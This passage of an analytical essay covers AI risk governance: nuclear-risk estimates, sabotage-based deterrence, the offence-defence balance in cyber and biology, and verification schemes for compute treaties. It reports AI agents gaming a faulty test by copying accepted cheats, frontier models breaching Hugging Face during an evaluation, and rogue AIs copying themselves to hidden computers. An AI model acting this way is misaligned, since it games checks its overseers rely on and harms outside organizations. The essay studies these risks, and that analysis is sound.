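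Nuclear deterrence has had several near misses. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training program made American computers show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a false alarm. In 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear launch.

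In these cases, warning systems failed but people caught the mistakes. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. That evidence comes mostly from wars that leaders had days or weeks to consider, whereas a nuclear alarm may leave them only minutes. An alarm about a rival's AI would probably allow more time. But Petrov would have known within half an hour whether the missiles were real, while a government might suspect a hidden AI project for years without finding out whether it existed.

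Published estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary widely. Martin Hellman's *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) puts the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would lead to a world war at between 0.02% and 0.5%. Luisa Rodriguez's *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) combines historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate a yearly risk of 0.38% for a nuclear war between those two countries and 1.1% for any nuclear war. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the median expert saw about a 5% chance of a nuclear conflict killing more than 10 million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) saw a 1% chance.

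The table converts these figures to a steady yearly risk and extends it.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | Risk over 10 years | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, low end | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Superforecasters, over 10 million deaths | about 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Experts, over 10 million deaths | about 0.24% | 2% | 22% |
| Rodriguez, United States and Russia | 0.38% | 4% | 32% |
| Hellman, high end | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
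| Rodriguez, any nuclear war | 1.1% | 10% | 67% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events, and a limited nuclear war might not destroy civilization. Still, all but the two lowest estimates imply at least a one-in-five chance of nuclear war within a century, which few people would call durable security.

MAIM could easily be riskier than nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence forbids one unmistakable act that neither side has an everyday reason to commit, whereas companies come closer to what MAIM forbids with every new model, and states would be expected to use some of their weapons. If rivals carried out one serious act of sabotage a year, and 1% of those acts led to nuclear war, sabotage alone would add about one percentage point to the yearly risk of nuclear war. But states have hacked and sabotaged one another for decades without starting a nuclear war, so the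 risk from each covert attack may be much lower than 1%, although there is no such record for missile strikes on a nuclear power's data centres.

### What a delay would buy

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, hope that it will hold off superintelligence for "some years", until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify, so it doesn't need to last a century. This weakens Abecassis's objection that sabotage only delays a project. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, ten years of MAIM would carry about a 5% chance of war, which might be worth accepting if the alternative is an immediate race.

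Whether a standoff is worth its risks depends on how much safer superintelligence becomes while it lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence today carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, that research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, and that the standoff carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophic war. The chance of avoiding both disasters is 70% with no delay. It rises to 81% with a 12-year delay, then falls as the risk of war accumulates, reaching 37% after a century. If the yearly risk of war is instead 0.2%, the best delay is about 26 years, and the chance of avoiding both disasters reaches 93%. A standoff can therefore be worth having for a while but dangerous to prolong indefinitely.

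The standoff may also become harder to maintain. As algorithms improve, a dangerous project may need fewer chips, which leaves rivals less to detect and destroy. States could use the extra years to hide and fortify their data centres instead of making AI safer. Delaney thinks the outcome depends crucially on verification, because a state that can't tell whether its rivals are complying will be tempted to break out first.

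Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threats to push states towards inspections, since neither side would want to live indefinitely with the fear of attack. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because states need inspections to know when an attack is justified but would have to threaten an attack to get them. Spying could solve this problem if it revealed enough to make the early threats believable. Otherwise a state would have to threaten something easier to find than a secret AI project, such as its rival's wider economy, and the rival would have good reason to treat that as blackmail.

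## Whether defence can outpace attack in a world of many AIs

Threats can't deter a terrorist who is willing to die, or an AI that has copied itself onto a thousand hidden computers. But such attackers would do little harm if their attacks rarely worked. Large cities contain thieves and murderers, yet most residents live safely because crime is risky and criminals are a small minority. A world of many AIs could be similarly safe without anyone in charge, if defending took fewer resources than attacking and most of the capable systems were aligned. The aligned systems would notice a rogue AI, cut off its money and computers, and eventually shut it down.

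The number of rogues the world could tolerate depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent or survive it. If attack takes three times as much as defence, a rogue needs 75% of the world's resources to overcome everyone else. If defence takes ten times as much as attack, the rogue needs only about 9%, and at a hundred times, about 1%. These figures assume that the defenders pool all their resources, which they rarely do.

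### When both sides invest more

AI will probably make both attack and defence cheaper, so the result depends on which side gains more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this for "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D and fixes them. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

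A × (N − D) / N

For a program with 100 flaws and two equally capable sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 95 | About 5 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker. Once each has found more than half of the flaws, they increasingly find the same ones, and the attacker has fewer that the defender hasn't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in ground invasions, because small armies leave gaps in a long front and large ones can fill it.

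They give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern. Full protection at any point has to defeat an attack there, and a large enough investment has to protect every point. With less investment, the attacker has to be able to find gaps. Finally, the overall attack has to fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it gets through at any of them.

Attackers often need only one flaw, however, so defence becomes very strong only when it is nearly complete. If the defender has fixed 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker who finds two can expect one of them to work. If the defender has fixed 98, the attacker has to find 50 to expect the same.

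In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) finds it reassuring that death rates from conflict show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between offence and defence. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it much easier to destroy a city, but fear of them may have prevented wars.

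A modest improvement in defence might not help. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. In the latter case, they have to arm heavily to deter each other, and any wars are large. When attack is overwhelmingly easier, wars are more likely but shorter and less destructive, though that would help little if even a short war could end civilization.

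### Building defences on purpose

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks people should choose to develop technologies that favour defence. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) calls this "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. It covers physical resilience, protection from disease, computer security and defences against misinformation. He prefers tools that protect people without giving a central authority power over them, such as air filters, vaccines, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact without revealing their identity. The essay suggests that mountains helped Switzerland remain free and decentralized by making it hard to conquer, and that distance might do the same for settlements in space.

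The Foresight Institute, which funds work on emerging technologies, accepts in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that many powerful AIs could spread dangerous technology and keep trying to overthrow one another. But it argues that a single controlling organization would be dangerous too, partly because that organization would probably put less effort into finding its AI's faults than a world of competitors and users would.

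One of Foresight's models for a safer world is seL4, the small core of a secure operating system. Each program gets only the permissions it needs, so a hacker who breaks into one can't easily reach the rest, and mathematical proofs support this separation. An autonomous system that used seL4 withstood attackers in a challenge run by DARPA, the American military research agency. Foresight also wants the National Security Agency to tell American companies about the flaws in their products that it has discovered or bought. That would help defenders, but the agency would lose some of its means of attack.

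### Finding and fixing software flaws

Software provides the best evidence so far. In spring 2026 Mozilla released an update to its Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that such tools will favour defenders. When only skilled people could find certain flaws, an attacker could spend months looking for one, while the defender had to find them all. Cheap automated searches reduce the attacker's advantage. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and concluded that "the defects are finite".

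In November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber identified another 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Programmers also keep adding new ones. If they add 20 a month and defenders find 10% of the total each month, the number of undiscovered flaws settles at about 200. If defenders find 80%, it settles at about 25. But if AI-written code introduces flaws ten times as fast, the number rises to 250 even if defenders still find 80%. Mozilla warns that AI could also make programs too complicated for people to understand.

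Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, and a published fix can show attackers where to look. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Working from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, the model used about $1,000 of computing to build a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer.

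According to a Russian-language report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), GLM 5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed, so careful defence can still make attacks much more expensive. In a separate test, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes.

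### How much a head start is worth

Defenders get some time to prepare because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) estimate the gap at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. Z.ai gave them slightly more time by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

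Whether six and a half months is enough depends on how quickly people repair their systems. If owners fix a quarter of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, about 15% are still exposed at the end. If they fix only 5% a month, as might happen with old hospital equipment, about 72% remain exposed. Many defenders also can't use the best models during that time. According to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*, only a few hundred approved organizations have access to the American models with the strongest cyber capabilities.

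The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of this timing. The first powerful AI prepares an attack, and the second, starting later, prepares a defence. The attacker wins if its preparation takes less time than the defender's delay and preparation combined. Suppose the attack takes 60 days to prepare and the defence takes 40, but the defender starts 30 days late. The attack is ready on day 60 and the defence on day 70, so the defender loses even though its preparation is quicker.

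Against criminals with open-weight models, defenders start about 195 days ahead. Even a defence that took 200 days would be ready before the attack, which would come on day 255. But if the newest and strongest model is itself the attacker, the defenders start late. The open-weight gap is therefore evidence about misuse, but weak evidence about loss of control.

Real attacks have so far done less damage than some people feared. In October 2026 companies disclosed so many serious flaws that commentators called it "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been freely available in April, a view Lambert still largely holds, though nervously. A criminal who finds a flaw still has to get people to visit a harmful page. But GLM-5.3 had been available for only about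 two months, and Lambert also reports that emergency security teams were under strain.

### Why disease is harder

A company can update millions of browsers in a week, faster than anyone can update the human immune system. Germs also copy themselves, while defenders have to make vaccines and deliver them to billions of people, some of whom will refuse. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future research, but their second condition, that enough investment can protect every point, looks hard to meet for them.

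After Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, Britain took about 11 months to start vaccinating the public. In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed a goal of 100 days. Even that could be too slow for a fast-spreading disease. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every five days, about 105 million will have caught it after 100 days. If it doubles every 20 days, the total is 3,200. Slowing a disease down could therefore matter as much as developing the vaccine quickly.

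Cleaner indoor air could help defenders because it works before anyone has identified the germ. Better ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps could make buildings safer from most airborne diseases. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air halved transmission, each would still infect 1.5 on average, and the epidemic would keep growing. If masks and testing then cut the remaining transmission by 40%, that number would fall to 0.9, and the epidemic would shrink. This does not require a single world government, although each country has to pay for its own buildings.

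A slow germ would require different defences. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981, and there is still no vaccine. Clean air would not stop a virus like HIV. Regular genetic sequencing of sewage and blood samples might reveal a new one much earlier, if someone looked for unfamiliar germs as well as known ones.

The safeguards on freely available AI are weak. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the potentially dangerous biology tasks in another evaluation. These tests measure what a model will answer and don't show that a novice could make a weapon. Laboratory skill and DNA suppliers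 that check their orders are still obstacles, but the defences are far from ready if those barriers fall.

### Persuasion and physical attack

Evidence about persuasion is thin. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,200 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. An AI could presumably use the same skill to mislead people. But the study tested only short conversations with volunteers, so it is weak evidence about whether AI could turn a whole country against its own interests, or whether people's own AI advisers could protect them.

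Garfinkel and Dafoe offer only theory about physical attack. In their example of missiles fired at a ship, more investment on both sides helps the attacker. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, the defender fires two at each missile, and every missile that gets past them hits. Ten missiles would score 0.1 hits on average, but 1,000 would score ten. Interceptors would get in one another's way long before they were packed closely enough to leave no gaps. Defensive drones might do better because they can hover and coordinate, and a large enough swarm might close the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

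### Would aligned AIs police the rest?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a world with many superintelligences would probably be safer than a world with only one. If each system had a 10% chance of being aligned, a single superintelligence would probably be misaligned, but about a tenth of a large population would be aligned and could defend human interests, perhaps as part of a coalition. They accept that people could still die as bystanders if the AIs fought a long war.

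This argument works only if the systems succeed or fail independently. If a million AIs are all copies of three models, there are only three independent chances of alignment. With a 10% chance for each model, the probability that at least one is aligned rises to 27%, but a lone aligned model might face two stronger enemies. Aligned systems might also change their behaviour when they work with others, or lose ground to less scrupulous competitors.

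Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how AI agents influence one another. In 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, the agents worked on programming problems that contained a faulty test. No correct answer could pass that test, and the instructions forbade agents from writing code just to get past it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, which cheated at very different rates depending on what it saw:

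| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat and an honest agent's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Vaid also put one persistent cheat into networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

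The results count against expecting a well-behaved majority to keep order automatically. Still, passing a faulty test is a minor offence, and every task was of the same kind. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the more reliable systems may not always come from the same company.

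Some modest rules helped without putting anyone in overall control. Warnings worked well if they came before the cheat was accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. Millions of AIs from rival companies would need to share such rules, and somebody would have to keep the records accurate.

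The AIs that defenders rely on may also become intruders. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had hacked Hugging Face during an internal test. ORF Middle East calls this the first reported case of frontier models breaching an outside company during a laboratory's own evaluation. Anthropic's models had also entered other organizations' systems during tests. These incidents did limited harm, and the companies could learn from them, but they show that a developer can lose control of a system it is watching closely. That makes it harder to assume that the strongest AIs will all be on the defenders' side.

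### Why one opening may be enough

Defenders have to stop every kind of attack, whereas an attacker can choose the weakest point. Suppose there are ten ways to cause a catastrophe, and the defence against each independently has a 99.9% chance of holding in any given year. All ten then have a 99% chance of holding for a year, but only a 37% chance of holding for a century. The odds would be even worse in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where individuals can build nuclear weapons from common materials, because so many people could attempt an attack.

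Defenders can respond by adding layers. If three independent layers each stop 99% of attacks, only one attack in a million gets through. Firefox, for example, runs each website inside a "sandbox", so a hacker who exploits a flaw in the code that displays pages still has to break out of the sandbox. But GLM 5.3 got through both layers. Layers are also less independent if the same AI model runs all of them. If one attack in 1,000 exploits a weakness they share, adding a fourth layer with the same weakness hardly helps.

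Defenders also don't have to stop every attack, as long as the damage is not permanent. People can recover from a blackout, a huge theft or even a terrible epidemic. Backups, spare parts and stockpiles help them recover from many different attacks, including ones nobody has foreseen. To cause extinction, a germ would have to reach remote islands and people in sealed shelters with stored food. This argument is strong when the attackers are criminals or terrorists, who usually can't hunt down the survivors, but a misaligned superintelligence could take control without destroying anything.

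Buterin accepts that good defences may not be ready in time. His follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), suggests that if legal liability for AI harms is not enough, governments should be ready to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. One version would require large AI machines to get weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. Even a world of many independent AIs would then have a shared way to slow or stop them, but each country would need to check that the others had not disconnected their machines from the approval system.

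## How rivals could verify each other's restraint

An emergency slowdown like the one Buterin suggests would work only if governments could check that nobody had kept their machines running. Any other agreement to limit AI would need similar checks, because two countries that would both rather be careful may race anyway if neither can tell what the other is doing. Rivals have solved this problem before. After the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of ground-launched missiles in 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. AI is harder to inspect because a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from outside the building, and the evidence needed to tell them apart may include a country's most valuable secrets.

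### What a rival can check

A government can learn the rough size of a rival's AI industry without any cooperation, but it needs the rival's help to find out what the chips are being used for.

| Question | How a rival could find out | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips does the country have? | Records from the few factories that make them, then tracking of each chip | The records may omit older or smuggled chips |
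| Where are its large data centres? | Satellite images, electricity use, spies | Many small sites might share one training run |
| Is it training a new model or only running an old one? | Inspectors on site, or devices that record traffic | The owner may refuse in order to protect its secrets |
| Which model is running? | Rerun a sample of the work with the declared model | The check covers only machines that inspectors know about |
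| Are its researchers inventing better methods? | Interviews, whistleblowers, spies | An idea leaves little physical evidence |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined which agreements states could verify. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover that work. They chose these pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would hold even if conditions turned out to be unfavourable.

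The report has three main findings. Many AI agreements look verifiable without speculative new technology, and a few years of serious effort could also make it possible to verify rules on what data centres develop and run. Detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas, especially weapons, will probably remain very hard to verify. Governments can make later agreements easier by investing in research and policy now.

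The "many" verifiable agreements do not yet include those that would matter most for preventing a catastrophe. The report rates states as already able to verify that partners are pooling resources for a shared project, but not that they are obeying rules about computations in data centres. It gives joint detection of AI emergencies only a "maybe", even after five years of work.

### A check that keeps secrets

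*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way to check computations without revealing them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the paper in June as a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes. Suppose China wants to check an American data centre, and each country assumes the other has some of the best hackers in the world.

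China first puts devices called network taps on the cables between the AI servers and the outside world. Without interpreting the data, a tap turns each batch into a "hash", a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Any change to the data would produce a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Only the hashes leave the building. The Americans keep the original data and a list of what each batch was, such as a user's question and the model's answer.

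The Americans will worry that the tap could leak their secrets, so a glass splitter gives them a copy of everything it sends. They calculate the same hashes themselves to confirm that it sends nothing else. Their own equipment then retransmits the signal, which removes any message hidden in its timing or in the light itself. Another splitter lets the Chinese confirm that nobody changed the hashes on the way.

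Later, perhaps much later, the Chinese pick some hashes at random and ask for a check of the work behind them. The Americans enter the corresponding data into a sealed environment inside their own facility, where each country has a computer it trusts. Each computer checks that the data matches the hash, then runs the declared model on the declared input to see whether it produces the recorded output. Both computers also check whether the agreement allows that model and use.

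The two computers compare their results, and no report leaves unless they match. If the check passes, the report might contain only the hashes that China asked about. If the Americans cannot produce the data, they fail the check outright. If the rerun gives a different output, or the two computers' results don't match, both countries have to investigate.

In this design, neither country has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya notes that researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The parts that both sides need to inspect here are even simpler. The most basic splitter, for example, is two strands of glass fused together.

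Checking a small random sample of computing jobs can be enough, because a state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to pass every check. If China checks one job in 1,000, a rival's secret project that needs 1,000 forbidden jobs has a 63% chance of failing at least one check, and a project that needs 10,000 is almost certain to fail one.

The rerun also has to match the original closely, or a cheat could hide forbidden work in the differences. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the same model can give slightly different results on different runs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding exactly. A related scheme, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, allows some mismatch but measures it. The more accurately rerunning the declared work predicts the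 output, the less the output can secretly carry of the results of other work.

The equipment could be fairly cheap. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya's earlier note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre itself, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Traffic between chips inside the building is much heavier and harder to tap.

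A more awkward problem is that an honest fault can look like cheating. If inspectors run a million checks a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing by accident, they will get about one false alarm a day. Treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but excusing them all would let cheats pass off violations as accidents. Cankaya wants both sides to learn the normal rate of faults beforehand and agree on an investigation that always ends in a finding of either error or malice. The paper leaves open how that investigation would work, and it may be harder to design than the taps.

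### From paper to hardware

Engineers have started to build parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is a good arrangement because companies that hope to sell verification equipment have reason to be optimistic about it.

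The work is at an early stage. According to *Fides*, an open-source software version of one such tap, Amodo reviewed 17 lines of engineering work its approach needs and rated only four as active. Most of the others had not started or were not on track. A rack holds only dozens of chips, while the largest training runs use hundreds of thousands. Neither project tests whether a government would let a rival's devices into its most sensitive buildings.

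### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, also from MIRI, would not depend on these devices. It would limit any training run to 10^24 FLOP and unmonitored runs to 10^22. To enforce these limits, members would track new chips from the factory and move any cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, though better technology might later make inspections less intrusive.

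This helps explain why Scher and colleagues could say in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, while the Oxford report rates rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable today. The Oxford report assumes that states will insist on keeping military and intelligence work secret, whereas MIRI's plan assumes that they will be frightened enough to let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

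The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and each could also verify compliance independently. They would try to bring in as many other countries as possible, because a pause by only a few countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

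Countries that joined could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. Those that stayed out would face controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. If a state or company still pursued superintelligence, coalition members could disrupt its project. This last step resembles MAIM, but inspectors would give the coalition better evidence than spies alone, and a state that complied could prove it.

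### Enough time to respond

If inspectors and spies together have a 20% chance of detecting a secret project each month, their chance of detecting it within a year is 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93%. But detection helps only if other countries can still stop the project. The breakout time, which is how long a cheat needs to reach the forbidden capability, must therefore be longer than the time other countries need to detect the violation and respond. The next table assumes that a response takes three months.

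| Breakout time | Chance of stopping the project if monthly detection is 20% | Chance if monthly detection is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 49% | 88% |
| 12 months | 87% | 99.8% |
| 24 months | 99% | Almost 100% |

With a 20% monthly chance of detection, a breakout would have to take about two years to provide even the 99% guarantee that the American Joint Chiefs once rejected as too weak. If countries agreed on penalties in advance and could respond within one month, the chance of stopping a six-month breakout would rise from 49% to 67%.

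These figures assume that the chance of detection each month is independent, but a project that escapes notice in January may escape in February for the same reason. Suppose half of all secret projects are in ordinary buildings, where inspectors have a 40% chance of finding them each month, and half are in places nobody thinks to look. The average chance in the first month is still 20%, but inspectors would find only about 50% of the projects within a year. Using several methods, such as electricity records, chip tracking and rewards for whistleblowers, would therefore be worth more than using the best one repeatedly.

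### When better algorithms outrun the limit

Breakout times shrink as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a fixed limit on computing allows six times as much effective training after one year and 36 times as much after two. A training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would then achieve what would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, and a secret project that once needed a year would need about ten days.

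The same progress makes small clusters that the treaty leaves unmonitored more capable. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. After two years of sixfold annual improvement, they could match the results of that run in 50 days. A hundred such clusters, worth about $50 million, could do so in about 12 hours if they could share the work without loss, a pessimistic assumption close to the one in the Oxford report.

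Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The 10^27 limit in Forethought's Intelsat plan would not have applied to them. They exceeded MIRI's limit of 10^24 by less than a hundredfold, so if algorithms became six times more efficient each year, comparable models could be trained under that limit within about two years and seven months.

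Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would soon be regulating ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes frontier AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, rely on whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in a training run would suggest forbidden research.

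Even an imperfect ban could gain time. If it cut the yearly improvement from sixfold to 1.5-fold, a fixed limit would allow 2.25 times as much effective training after two years instead of 36 times. After ten years, however, it would allow 58 times as much. The ban would also become harder to enforce as AI systems learned to do the research themselves, because inspectors would then have to watch how people used existing models as well as what researchers did.

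Restricting research could block a lot of useful work, because a method that trains a medical model with less computing might also help to train a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars and keep the restrictions as limited as they could, but officials would still have to decide which mathematical ideas were too dangerous to publish. A broad ban might also slow alignment research, and one suggested condition for lifting the restrictions is a years-long record of success in that research.

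### The last months of a race

Verification is least reliable when rivals are closest to AGI. Tan, whose model of two rivals near AGI appeared earlier, finds that verification slows a race but leaves it unstable near the end. One possible reason, based on the breakout arithmetic, is that a country two months from AGI gains little from knowing that its rival is obeying the rules today if the rival could finish before anyone detected a change and responded.

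Tan's proposed treaty to share the proceeds of AGI would reduce the advantage of coming first. Suppose AGI is worth 1,000, has an even chance of being aligned and costs 10 to deploy. If the winner takes everything, leading is worth 490 more than following. If the follower receives 45% of the value, the difference falls to 40, which a modest penalty could outweigh. If the follower receives 49%, leading and following are worth the same.

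The follower has to believe it will get its share, though, and it might be impossible to hold a country with superintelligence to its promise. Inspectors could help if the agreement gave both countries something they could check before the race ended, such as joint control of the model weights or a large share of the computers that would run the finished system. A promise of future profits would reassure the follower much less.

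### What governments and companies have agreed

Amodo presents verification technology as a way to build the slowdown tools that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for in July 2026. Since then, the United States and China have talked more about AI but agreed on very little that inspectors could check.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, note that the September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.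 ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the dialogue would let the United States and China share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel could also help a verification agreement, because a government could use it to explain a suspicious event before its rival reacted. But two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

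Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more specific result from Bessent, who said the leaders agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. The Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for cooperation on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention a military agreement.

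If the leaders did make that promise, they chose one of the hardest to verify. The Oxford report rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and only "limited" after five years of serious work. A tap on a data centre would not reveal whether an officer had considered an attack or just pressed a button when the AI recommended it.

The dispute over chips also makes verification harder. Three days before the summit, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200s it could still buy because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. MIRI's plan to track new chips relies on there being few factories and suppliers. If China develops a separate supply chain, outsiders will find it harder to count Chinese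 chips without China's help.

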